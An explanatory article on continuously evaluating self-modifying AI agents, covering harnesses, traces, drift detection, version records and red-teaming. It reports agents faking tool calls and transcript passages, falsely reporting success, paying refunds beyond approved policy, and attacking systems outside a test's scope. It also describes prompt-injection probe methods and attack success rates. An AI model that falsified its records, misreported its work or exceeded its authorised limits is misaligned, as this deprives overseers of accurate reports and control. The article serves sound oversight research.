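# Evaluating and Changing AI Agents While They Run: Continuous Risk Assessment of Self-Modifying Systems

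## Agents, their architecture and how it changes after release

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) carries out a task over many steps. It uses tools to look up records, run code, send messages or make payments. Companies use agents for work such as customer support and software development. Developers test an agent before release, but it can keep changing afterwards. Its operators revise it, and some agents also rewrite the instructions, notes and tools that shape what they do later. Because the original tests covered an earlier version, operators who want to know how the agent behaves now, and how much harm it could do, have to keep measuring it while it runs.

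*Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes Alice, a fictional customer-service agent at a global online retailer. Alice starts with a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before every conversation), the company's policy documents, and tools for looking up orders and paying refunds. Over thousands of conversations, it learns how customers phrase their problems and when exceptions tend to arise. Occasionally it offers a partial refund or a goodwill gesture that the policy does not cover. Customers like this, and Alice moves away from the rules its owners approved. Experimenters have measured over-refunding in working agents too.

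### The model and the harness

Engineers divide an agent into a model, M, and a harness, H. The model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration that govern how the model runs in its task environment. Some researchers call the harness a "scaffold". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from one call to the next, so if the refund agent remembers a customer from last month, the harness stored that memory and added it to the model's input.

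Wei and colleagues list seven functions that a harness performs at runtime, when a released agent is doing real work. One piece of software may perform several of them. The last column gives an example for the refund agent.

| Function | What it does | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and execution control | Starts, continues and stops model and tool calls; recovers from failures | Ends the run when the ticket closes |
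| Tool and skill orchestration | Gives the model callable tools and stored procedures | Order lookup, refund payment |
| Context construction | Assembles the text that the model receives at each call | System prompt, policy, the conversation so far |
| Memory and state management | Keeps information across calls or sessions | Notes on earlier refund cases |
| Context compaction | Shortens the text to fit the model's input limit | Summary of a long complaint |
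| Scheduling and coordination | Passes work to other agents or background jobs | A question to the logistics agent about a late return |
| Execution infrastructure | Enforces permissions and records activity | The refund limit, the payment log |

An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together. The harness can have a very large effect. Wei and colleagues reproduce results from a spreadsheet benchmark on which GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, went from 29.89% to 77.58% accuracy with the same weights but a revised harness and skills. GPT-5.5, a later model, scored 37.37% in the original set-up. An operator who tracks only the model's version number could therefore miss a larger change than a new model would bring.

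Changing the harness also avoids the cost of retraining, and it works on models that a customer can reach only through a vendor's interface. Engineers can compare two versions of the instructions and code line by line, whereas tracing a difference in behaviour to a difference in weights can take further experiments.

### From one run to the next version

Each run of an agent leaves a trace: the record of its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. An evaluator, which may be a program, a model or a person, then scores it. Wei and colleagues write this as

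τ ~ Run(M, H, E),  y = J(τ)

where E is the task environment, τ the trace, J the evaluator and y the score. The tilde marks a random draw. The same model and harness can produce a good trace on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday with nothing having changed in between, which is one reason why a single run proves little.

The evaluator also needs to check more than what the agent says happened. A flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the outcome is what the payment ledger shows.

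Scores become changes through a loop. In round k, the current harness Hₖ₋₁ produces a batch of traces, Bₖ, and an update rule turns the old harness and the batch into the next harness:

Hₖ = Update(Hₖ₋₁, Bₖ)

The update rule covers diagnosis, a proposed revision, an assessment and a decision to accept or reject the revision. After a rejection, Hₖ equals Hₖ₋₁.

Suppose the refund agent's evaluator is a customer satisfaction score. After a week, the traces show that customers with lost parcels give low marks. The agent proposes a note telling itself to offer a partial refund at once when a parcel is missing. Satisfaction rises in a trial, so the system accepts the note and includes it in every later conversation. Each step worked as designed, but nobody asked whether the company wanted to pay these refunds. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683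 papers, guards against this by giving the selection step two separate inputs. One is an estimate of how useful the change is, which is all the satisfaction score provides, and the other is evidence that the change is safe and authorised.

Wei and colleagues restrict the loop so that a proposed revision may alter checks that the agent runs on itself inside H, but not J, the final evaluator. J stays outside the editable surface, which is everything the agent is technically able to change. An agent with write access to its own satisfaction score could raise the score without serving anyone better.

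### Retries, redevelopment and self-evolution

People use the word "adapt" for at least three kinds of change in an agent, and only some of them make an earlier test obsolete.

A retry happens within one run. When the refund tool times out, the agent calls it again or works from a cached copy of the order. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counts such responses among the improvements that agents make at runtime. These responses can rescue a task, but they leave M and H unchanged for the next customer. Ren and colleagues assign them to an execution state, which includes things like intermediate plans and short-term working memory, and which the system typically discards when the task ends.

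Redevelopment is work that people do on an agent away from live use. Developers read the traces and then tighten a content filter, rewrite the prompt or replace the model before releasing a new version. The agent may change a great deal, but the change has a date and an author, and developers can rerun their old tests on the new version before any customer uses it.

An agent modifies itself when it changes its own harness or model in a way that affects later runs. Self-evolution is repeated self-modification driven by feedback from the agent's own work. Wei and colleagues set two conditions for self-evolution in the harness. First, the system must use feedback from its own runs to build or select revisions, and must keep the mechanism for doing so again. Second, it must store the accepted revisions and load them in a later run. Learning a reusable procedure or changing the policy on what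 to remember can qualify, but adding lines to a log under fixed rules does not.

Whether a change persists across runs can depend simply on where the agent stores it. Xia and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent, "I meant 'quarterly' instead of 'monthly'". If the agent keeps the correction only until the conversation ends, it has adjusted within a run, but if it writes the correction to a memory that later conversations load, it has modified itself. The stored correction may then affect users who do mean "monthly".

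Researchers disagree about how independent an agent must be to count as self-evolving. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the term for agents that decide when and what to change without human approval at each step. Wei and colleagues allow a person to approve every revision. The stricter definition is useful for studying attacks on the least supervised systems. The looser one is better for deciding whether an old test still applies, because each new note changes a refund agent from the version that was tested, even if a supervisor approves it.

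"Evolution" does not imply improvement either. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), agents revised their own skills, the written procedures they load for a task, over thirty rounds without feedback. The average pass rate fell from 39.9% to 26.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 52.9% to 40.2% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Chance does not explain the losses, since the revised skill did worse than the original in all 16 full evaluations of GPT-5.6-Luna and all four of GPT-6.1-Sol. Much of the loss came early. Averaged over every run, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate was down 8.4 points after one round and 13.0 points after thirty. These agents lacked the feedback that the loop described above depends on, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well a supervised loop works, but it does show how quickly an agent can damage its own instructions when no evaluator checks the changes.

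### How a passed test goes out of date

Anthropic gives a sample test for this kind of agent, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. To pass, the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. The database must show a processed refund and a resolved ticket. A second model checks the tone, the clarity of the explanation and whether the agent's answer is based on the policy it retrieved.

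Suppose the refund agent passes on every attempt, and the retailer releases it. In the first month, a courier loses a parcel, and a supervisor approves a refund of 140 as an exception. The agent stores an accurate note of the case. Some weeks later, the harness condenses old notes to save space and drops the mention of the supervisor, leaving only "lost parcel, refund in full." After several similar cases, the agent makes full refunds for lost parcels a standing procedure.

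Chen and colleagues describe this kind of path in general terms. The same content may be harmless as temporary context, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes part of a workflow rule. They separate permission to store something from authority to let it influence a later decision. The retailer had allowed the note to be stored, but nobody ever gave it authority over payments, and no single step looks like a failure.

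The old test can now miss the problem in two ways. If engineers run it on the configuration they released, with an empty memory, the agent passes because that configuration never changed. If they run it on the live agent with its accumulated notes, the agent may still pass, because the customer in the test has a different complaint and the agent never uses the faulty procedure. A test case about a lost parcel would expose the problem, but nobody had a reason to write one before release.

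Operators of ordinary software rely on version control, monitoring and rollback (restoring an earlier version). Biswas and colleagues argue that each falls short for agents that change after release. A saved copy of the first prompt misses everything the agent has picked up since, and figures for speed, cost or accuracy give little sign of how its reasoning has shifted. They propose saving the agent's accumulated experience as a series of versions, so that engineers can replay the parts of its history where a habit formed. They illustrate this design with Alice but have not tested it. Rollback also leaves the agent's effects on the world in place, a limit that Wei and colleagues stress for robots and public services. The retailer can quickly delete the lost-parcel procedure, but doing so won't recover the refunds.

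Agents can get worse without adopting any bad rule. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested ten memory systems over timelines of 50 sessions, with ten checkpoints, by asking questions about earlier events. A strong model given the complete history could answer nearly all of them, so the difficulty lay in what the memory systems supplied. The study attributes the decline to how an agent interacts with its memory architecture, and a test at the first session cannot detect it.

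Company rules and customer expectations also change, as they do in the story of Alice, so even an agent that hasn't changed can fail. If the retailer lowers its refund limit to 50, a test that still accepts 100 will pass the wrong behaviour. Engineers call all of these gradual changes drift, whether they affect the agent's behaviour, its tasks or its evaluator. As a partial remedy, Anthropic recommends that once an agent passes a set of tests almost every time, the team should run that set continuously as a regression suite, to check that the agent still does what it used to do properly. This helps to the extent that the suite covers the behaviour that drifts.

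### Evaluation and risk assessment

Even recent test results do not settle whether an agent is safe enough to leave running. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that people often conflate evaluation with risk assessment. Evaluation establishes empirically whether failures occur, how often and under which conditions. Risk assessment identifies possible future harms, estimates their likelihood and severity, and sets out what risk an organisation will accept.

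Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 conversations a month with a limit of $100 per refund, and an evaluation finds that it makes an improper payment in one conversation out of 200. That is about 50 improper payments a month, with a total loss of at most about $5,000. If the retailer raises the limit to $1,000 and the agent behaves as before, the measured rate is still one in 200, but the possible monthly loss is ten times as large. Severity also depends on who receives the money. An overgenerous refund to a real customer costs the retailer only the amount paid, but a payment to a fraudster who got past the identity check may also expose someone's account, so an assessor would rate it as more severe.

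Risk assessment and evaluation depend on each other. El Filali and Bedar consider a list of feared harms largely symbolic if no measurements support it. A failure rate of one in 200 cannot be judged until someone has decided what rate is tolerable. For an agent that changes, the failure rate needs to be measured again as the agent drifts, and the list of harms needs to be revised as its permissions, tools and users change.

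### Managing systems and managed systems

Software engineers were working on systems that change themselves while running long before language models existed. In 2001, IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to administer. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described the proposed solution, in which systems manage themselves once administrators have given them high-level objectives. Researchers in the field that grew from this idea call such systems self-adaptive.

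*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-adaptive system as having two parts. The managed system does the job that users care about, and the managing system monitors and adjusts it. In a routine engineers call the MAPE-K loop, the managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings, analyses whether the system is meeting its goals, plans a change and executes it, using shared knowledge at every step. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) gives the example of a network of battery-powered sensors, in which the managed system collects readings about locks and temperatures and the managing system changes network settings to save energy.

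The loop applies fairly easily to the refund agent. A managing system would monitor refund amounts and complaints, detect in its analysis that the average refund has risen above what policy allows, plan a response, such as removing a suspect procedure, and execute it. Its knowledge would include the policy, past cases and earlier versions of the harness.

The older systems resemble language-model agents less in how they produce changes. In the older systems, a managing system often picks from a short list of options. Mahdavi Hezavehi cites a controller for small drones that has three strategies: stabilise the aircraft, hold it in a loiter, or land it. Engineers can examine each of those in advance, and in other systems they use formal methods to check the options against set limits. A language-model agent writes its changes in English or in code, so engineers have no such list to examine.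 The effect of a sentence such as "be flexible with loyal customers" depends on how the model applies it in future conversations.

The agent also takes over much of the analysis and planning that the managing system used to do. In some designs, the two are nearly inseparable. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* notes that the agent can rewrite parts of the update function. The older field's methods for choosing a change at runtime mostly weigh the expected benefit and sometimes the cost, but Mahdavi Hezavehi finds that they rarely estimate risk.

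Someone or something still has to judge the changes a system makes to itself, and two predecessors of today's agents handled this in opposite ways. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but, according to Ren and colleagues, relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove the bad ones. The Gödel Machine, a theoretical design Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2003, may rewrite any part of itself, including its own theorem prover, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward.

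A busy customer-service agent has too many conversations for one user to review, and no known proof covers how a new note affects a language model, so recent designs rely on measurement. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) restore the older division of labour where they think it matters most: the agent may propose a change to its instructions, but a separate program decides whether the change persists. The agent cannot access the evaluator, the program that admits changes, the recorded cases used for testing or the record of past decisions. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent does not try to get around these barriers, and they concede that the program cannot detect damage to behaviour that its recorded cases never exercise. With the refund agent, the program would miss damage to the handling of lost parcels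 until the evaluator received a trace of such a case.

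## Recording and judging an agent while it runs

### What a trace contains

Evaluators work from traces, and a useful trace covers much more than the conversation. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) released 10,796 traces from AI-Q, an NVIDIA research assistant that searches documents and the web and then writes reports. Each file holds one complete run in OpenTelemetry, an open format for monitoring software. The format divides a run into spans, each containing the input and output of one operation, such as a search or a call to the model. Links between spans show which operation started which.

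For a complaint about a lost parcel, the refund agent's trace might have one span for the whole conversation, with spans beneath it for the order lookup, the search of stored notes, each model call and the payment. If the agent paid 140 when the limit was 100, an engineer can follow the links back from the payment and find that the amount came from an old note, whereas the conversation alone would show no sign of the overpayment.

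The harness usually writes the trace, so engineers also need evidence that does not pass through the harness. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, collects process and network events from the operating system, because a tool's output may not reveal everything the tool did. Agents can also falsify the record. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, agents shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from those that ran. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an independent investigation that found faked passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The fakes were small, and the investigators did not establish that any agent had altered earlier entries. The refund agent's operators can use the payment ledger as a simple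 independent record.

### Which version produced the trace

Engineers can compare traces over time only if they know which version of the agent, including its harness, produced each one. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack systems outside a test's scope can fall by more than a factor of 100 when the models run in a production harness instead of a research one. That figure comes from preliminary experiments with a single evaluation.

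Gertler and colleagues propose five linked records. At release, the developer records what ships and which parts may change later. Each run then adds its starting configuration, any material changes, and its final configuration and outcome. A change is material if it alters the model, any of eight harness components, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The entry for each change gives the old and new values, who or what requested it, who authorised it, how long it applied and whether anyone reversed it. With such a log, the retailer could find the day the mention of a supervisor disappeared from the agent's notes.

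The eight components largely match the seven harness functions in the earlier table. However, Gertler and colleagues separate the sandbox, which limits what code can reach, from the permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking. Either can fail while the other works. For example, an agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files it should have asked about first.

The scheme is a proposal. Gertler and colleagues found no built-in equivalent of the run-level records in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although session logs and file histories allow a partial reconstruction. They also want the harness to write its log to storage that the agent cannot edit, and engineers to compare the log with the configuration in force. Otherwise, an agent that can disable an approval step could omit that change from its own record.

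A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses at which vendors serve models, every hour for more than four months. Their test sends the letter "x" and requests a single token, a word or part of a word, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two batches:

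S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two batches. To check whether S is unusually large, the test pools the batches, splits the pool at random many times and counts how often a split gives a larger S.

The monitoring flagged more than 30 likely changes, including nine across the 14 endpoints of one provider. On 290 deliberately altered models, the test scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of altered from unaltered models. Repeating a set of algebra questions scored 0.878 and costs $332 per endpoint each year, compared with 14 cents for the test. The test cannot distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or different hardware. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many vendors,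 return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only outputs, which it monitors on prompts where a model is close to switching between them. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only outputs.

### Choosing sessions and scoring them

A retailer with 10,000 conversations a month can run cheap checks on all of them and examine a fraction closely. A random sample supports an estimate of the overall failure rate, but it can miss a problem that affects only one kind of case. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild loss of quality confined to one topic. A cheap model judge scored every item, and a stronger judge scored a sample. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the loss, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the items. With the same budgets, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it. The retailer would do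 better to sample lost parcels, late returns and billing errors separately.

Reviewers can also look for failures by reading the most suspicious runs first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies false successes, runs in which an agent reports success although the task failed. A small program trained on the wording of traces ranked runs from a customer-service benchmark by how likely they were to be false successes. The top 10% of its ranking contained 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge's ranking. Half of the runs in that top 10% were false alarms, so out of 1,000 runs, reviewers would read 100, find about 50 false successes and miss about 19. False successes would make up 50% of the runs they read but about 7% of all runs, so the retailer still needs a random sample to estimate how often its agent fails.

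Rules take less computation than other evaluators. In their tests of AI-Q, Ghosh and colleagues use exact text matching to detect a phishing link in a report. A rule for the refund agent can compare every payment with the limit. Rules always give the same result for the same input, but they cover only what someone can specify exactly.

A model judge or a person has to decide whether the agent explained the policy clearly. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, with narrow instructions for each attack and three possible scores (0, 0.5 and 1). On 99 reports that people had also scored, the judge matched the human score on 76.8%, scored attacks too low on 14.1% and too high on 9.1%. The team also reports 98% agreement within half a point, but a judge that always answered 0.5 would reach 100% on that measure. Such scoring errors do more lasting damage when a judge's scores determine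 which changes an agent keeps.

Xia and colleagues propose sending a case to a human reviewer when the automatic result is uncertain, ambiguous or high-risk. This rule can miss cases where the automatic judge is confident but wrong, so people should also check a random sample of its confident verdicts.

Real outcomes can show that any of these evaluators is wrong. Kuang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when evidence from the environment confirms its effect. They do not count cases where the agent only agrees to do harm, or tries and fails. That evidence can arrive late, though. A refund appears in the ledger almost at once, but the retailer may not learn for weeks that the "lost" parcel had reached the customer, so any score for that run is provisional until then.

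### Privacy and retention

A customer-service trace contains names, addresses, order histories and sometimes financial details that the customer didn't need to send. Xia and colleagues faced this problem with an assistant for Australian tax professionals. They listed accidental submission of personal financial data as a risk and made privacy protection an evaluation criterion. Collecting less data protects customers but gives engineers less information when something goes wrong.

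Ghosh and colleagues recommend structured records of limited length. In their design, a safety monitor's temporary working state disappears when the task ends, but the records that pass between steps often remain for debugging, replay or audit. Gertler and colleagues log material changes without requiring a copy of every model output. A public version of their record can leave out private prompts and identify the exact files by their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. Authorised auditors still need access to the files themselves.

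Suppose the retailer deletes conversations after 30 days and keeps only the hash of each stored note. If someone still has a copy of a note, the retailer can later confirm that it was in use, but it cannot rebuild a note from its hash or replay the conversation. Replacing names and addresses with placeholders would preserve most refund cases, but it would destroy the evidence in cases where the agent confused two customers with similar names.

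Slow drift is also difficult to assess because the traces needed for comparison may be older than the retention period. An operator can keep monthly scores for each version after deleting the conversations, but it cannot apply a new evaluator to the deleted text. Logging is also a legal requirement for some systems. For example, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

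### Judging the parts of an agent

An agent can get the right result in the wrong way. If the refund agent skips the identity check and the customer happens to be genuine, neither the ledger nor the customer's rating shows the mistake. Evaluators can find such problems by scoring the intermediate steps.

| Part | What an evaluator checks | A failure that a good final answer can hide |
|---|---|---|
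| Plan | Whether the steps are complete and in order | The agent planned to pay before checking identity |
| Retrieval | Whether the agent found the current policy and relied on it | It used last year's policy, which gave the same answer |
| Tool calls | Whether it chose the right tool and supplied valid arguments | It looked up the wrong order first and exposed another customer's data |
| Guardrails | Whether they block bad actions and allow good ones | A limit failed to trigger, but the model happened to stop |

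Engineers can turn some of these checks into formal rules. *Detecting Architectural Erosion using Runtime Verification* (Marmsoler and Petrovska, 2019) describes a method for software whose components appear, disappear and reconnect while it runs. An architect writes a rule about the components, and the method generates a monitor that raises an alarm when the running software breaks the rule. In the paper's example of an online shop, adding a product to a basket must create a new item, and the basket must then set the item's price and name, in that order. Marmsoler and Petrovska tried the method on an open-source Java application and on proprietary C software from the car industry. A comparable rule for the refund agent would require an identity check before every payment. The monitor would keep working after the agent rewrote its own instructions, as long as the agent could not edit the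 monitor or bypass the monitored tools.

When security testers attack an agent, the attack can fail for reasons that reveal little about the part they want to test. Suppose a tester plants a malicious instruction in one of the documents that AI-Q searches, and the final report shows no sign of it. The model may have resisted the instruction, or the search may never have returned the document. Ghosh and colleagues separate these possibilities with a method called Agent Red Teaming via Probes. An injection probe inserts the malicious text directly into the search results, as if the search had found it. Evaluation probes then measure its effect at several later points.

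In the AI-Q tests, those points were the first summary of the sources, the revised summary and the final report. The team defined 22 attack scenarios, wrote or generated 21 attacks for each and ran every attack five times, which gave 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores. The revision step cut the average risk score of attacks hidden in search results by 68%, and the final step cut it by 65%. Scores for harmful requests from the user instead rose between the first summary and the final report. Attacks succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 scenarios.

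Scores for the final report alone would have shown fairly low risk from poisoned documents, but not where the protection came from. A developer who removed the revision step to save time could have removed much of the protection with it. The scores assume that the search returns the poisoned text. If it does so with probability p, and the text then causes harm with probability q, the overall probability of harm is p × q, and the probes measure only q. The paths would also be harder to map in an agent that chooses its own steps than in AI-Q, which follows a fixed sequence.

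### Tracing failures to parts and combinations

Engineers can test whether a part caused a failure by rerunning the case with that part changed. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses paired runs to isolate the effect of memory. It records action drift if the agent chooses a different tool, supplies different arguments or arranges its calls differently. Outcome drift covers the later effects on security and on the task. If the refund agent tries to pay 140 when it has its lost-parcel note but asks for approval when it doesn't, the note has caused action drift. If the payment system then blocks the transfer, the money is safe, but the note still needs fixing.

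Changing one part at a time can miss a failure that two parts cause together. For example, a generous note may do little harm under a refund limit of 50, and a limit of 1,000 may be safe without the note. Engineers would have to test all four combinations to see that the danger comes from combining the note with the higher limit.

In a larger test, Kuang and colleagues ran three models in each of three harnesses on 450 cases in which an agent reads malicious instructions during a harmless task. The cases cover nine routes by which the instructions reach the agent, such as stored memory, files and messages from other agents, and five kinds of damage, such as leaking or altering data. Attacks succeeded in 37.46% of the 4,050 runs. The success rate was 4.44% for Claude Opus 5, 49.11% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.81% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, while the averages for the three harnesses differed by only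 5.41 percentage points.

The study also reports that the harness's effect depends on the model. Of the two weaker models, DeepSeek was more vulnerable in the Codex and OpenClaw harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more vulnerable in Claude Code, but only by four cases out of 450, which could easily be chance. The results for legitimate tasks are much clearer. Claude Opus 5 completed 73.33% of them in Claude Code but only 26.89% in Codex, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol completed 77.33% and 68.89%, respectively. Some types of attack also succeeded often despite low average success rates. Malicious instructions that arrived over the network and aimed to destroy important files or functions succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 17 of 30 runs, including all ten in Claude Code.

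### Building new tests from traces

Kuang and colleagues used traces to construct these cases as well as to score them. A generator writes a case with an ordinary task, the malicious text, a starting environment and a program that checks for the damage. The system freezes the case, runs it three times and keeps it if the attack works at least twice. Otherwise, it sends the traces and a judge's comments back to the generator, which revises the case without changing the attack's entry point or intended damage. Successful cases also serve as examples for later ones.

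The traces came from sandboxes rather than live use. The system kept only attacks that had already worked on one combination of model and harness, so the 37.46% figure does not estimate how often an arbitrary attack would succeed. This selection may also have favoured attacks suited to that combination.

A retailer could adapt the loop to its own failures. After discovering the lost-parcel procedure, it could turn the trace into a test with an invented customer, check that the faulty version fails, and add the test to its regression suite. But scores become hard to compare as the suite grows. If the pass rate falls from 95% to 88%, the agent may have got worse or the tests may have got harder. Kuang and colleagues avoid this within their study by testing every configuration on the same frozen set. An operator that updates its tests can run the same version of the agent on the old and new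 editions to see how much of the change in score comes from the tests.

### Turning results into changes

Xia and colleagues describe a reference architecture (a general plan for building such systems) in which evaluation results feed back into the agent. It has three layers. The supply chain layer covers the work before release, including design, data, choice of model and system tests. It stores test cases, results and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) for later comparison. The agent layer contains the agent, including its planning, memory and guardrails, along with the users, tools and knowledge bases around it. The operation layer contains the evaluators and the monitoring equipment.

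The operation layer sends each problem either to the agent for immediate adjustment at runtime or to developers for redevelopment. New failures also become test cases. Xia and colleagues warn that too many runtime adjustments can make an agent unstable. Any adjustment the agent saves for later runs needs an entry in the version record, as a new release does.

The evidence for this design comes mostly from work before release. Xia and colleagues applied their process to the Australian tax assistant, but their part in the project largely ended before deployment, and they tested monitoring in a simulated environment. They assessed the architecture by comparing it with two earlier designs and with a standard list of software qualities. They have not yet shown that the full loop improves an agent in live use.

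Their review of existing practice shows why they wanted such a loop. It covers 134 academic sources and 27 tools, frameworks and platforms, mostly from industry.

| | Academic sources (134) | Industry sources (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only before deployment | 125 (93%) | 12 (44%) |
| Evaluation only after deployment | 3 (2%) | 4 (15%) |
| Continuous evaluation | 6 (4%) | 11 (41%) |
| Automated evaluators only | 118 (88%) | 12 (44%) |
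| Automated and human evaluators | 12 (9%) | 12 (44%) |
| Mainly human evaluators | 4 (3%) | 3 (11%) |

The team searched in June 2024 and added some important sources later. Agent Red Teaming via Probes, *EvoRiskBench* and Li's monitor all came afterwards, so the 93% figure is best read as describing the field in mid-2024. The industry column shows what tools offer or describe, which may not reflect how often companies use them.

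The review also reports that 66% of academic sources rely mainly on aggregate scores, such as overall success rates, and that 66% mainly evaluate the model instead of the whole system. The counts for these two questions are identical in every category, for both academic and industry sources. The reviewers may have classified the sources only once for both questions, so the figures should not count as two independent findings.

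### Reviewing the architecture with scenarios

Traces show only what has already happened. Software architects have two well-known methods for reviewing designs by working through events that may never have occurred.

The Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM) is a way to assess how easy a system is to modify. Participants list future uses and changes. A scenario is direct if the present architecture supports it and indirect if the architecture would have to change. For each indirect scenario, reviewers identify the affected components and estimate the effort. If many unrelated scenarios require changes to the same component, that component probably does too many jobs. For the refund agent, a new reason for returning goods might be direct, while a rule that two supervisors must approve large refunds might require changes to permissions, scheduling and the payment tool.

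Reviewers use the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) to assess several qualities of a system at once, such as speed, security and ease of modification. They build a utility tree that breaks business goals down into qualities and then into concrete scenarios, and rank each scenario by importance and difficulty. They then identify risks, decisions that appear safe, sensitivity points (decisions that strongly affect one quality) and tradeoff points (decisions that help one quality but harm another). How long the refund agent keeps customer notes is a tradeoff point, because longer storage gives it more experience to draw on but puts more personal data at risk.

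A human ATAM review typically takes three to four person-weeks, which is too slow for an agent that changes every few days. Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, automated both methods by giving language models the roles of customer, manager, architect and evaluation team. The models work on a shared file while an ordinary program controls whose turn it is. For example, the manager might propose a scenario with no downtime during major updates, and the architect can reject it if the system's constraints rule it out.

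The researchers compared the agents' results with 39 published human evaluations, 18 using ATAM and 21 using SAAM. The agents received descriptions of each system but not the human findings. Two of the researchers rated the agents' reports from 1 to 5. Depending on the model and method, average relevance ranged from 3.9 to 4.5 and average completeness from 3.2 to 3.9. The study's summary gives 4.5 and 3.9 as its main results, but the relevance score comes from Gemini 3 Flash using ATAM and the completeness score from Claude 4.5 Sonnet using SAAM. Kakran and colleagues give no single accuracy figure, and the ratings do not measure what share of the risks found by human teams the agents also found.

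The agents tended to list too many minor risks alongside the serious ones. They also found at least one plausible concern that the human team had missed, about how much time realistic missile simulations would take in a military system called Wargame 2000. The case studies were already public, so some of the human findings may have been in the models' training data. The inputs were also clean summaries from academic papers, and Kakran and colleagues say the results are probably a best case because a real company's documents are incomplete and contradictory.

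Runs averaged between 140 and 391 seconds, and the most expensive cost about 40 cents. At that price, an operator could request a new draft review whenever the version record shows a new tool or permission, and have an architect check the serious items. The review would still depend on an accurate description of the agent, because if the description omits a procedure the agent has added, the reviewers will assess an outdated architecture.

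### Detecting drift

An agent can drift within a single run, gradually leaving its assigned role or moving towards an unsafe action. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested monitors on 72 recorded runs, 38 of which contained a violation. A model judge that was given one step at a time caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Giving it three steps of context raised detection to 57.9% but also raised false alarms to 47.1%. A keyword monitor caught 44.7%, often too late, because it reacted only when the agent called a dangerous tool. The study's own monitor, a Markov model that estimates where a run is heading from its current state, caught more than 90% with false alarms below 15% at suitable settings. Only 34 of the runs were safe, so each false alarm moved the false alarm rate by about three points.

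*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) reports better results for its own detector. With two of the models tested, the detector scored above 93% on every benchmark on a measure that combines missed drift with false alarms, and it left at least 95.8% of harmless runs unflagged. With a smaller model, it did worse on subtle cases, especially in medical traces.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce a large workload when failures are rare. At the refund agent's earlier rate of 50 improper payments in 10,000 conversations, a detector that flags 4.2% of the other conversations would raise about 418 false alarms. Even if it caught every improper payment, only about one alarm in nine would be real. The same detector would look much better on a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad runs. There is even less evidence about the everyday performance of *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a detector intended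 for agents in production. Its authors tested it on 100 prompts they wrote themselves and have not yet followed real users over time.

Other drift appears over weeks or months as a change in average scores. When scores fall, the agent may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. Li distinguishes the two with anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor after every few live items. The anchors and their human scores stay the same, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores suggests that the judge has changed.

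If y is the judge's score for an anchor and h the human score, both between 0 and 1, the monitor computes g = (y − h + 1)/2 and compares it with q₀, the average value of g at the start. It then treats the evidence like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1, and to detect a stricter judge it multiplies that wealth after each anchor by

e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g)

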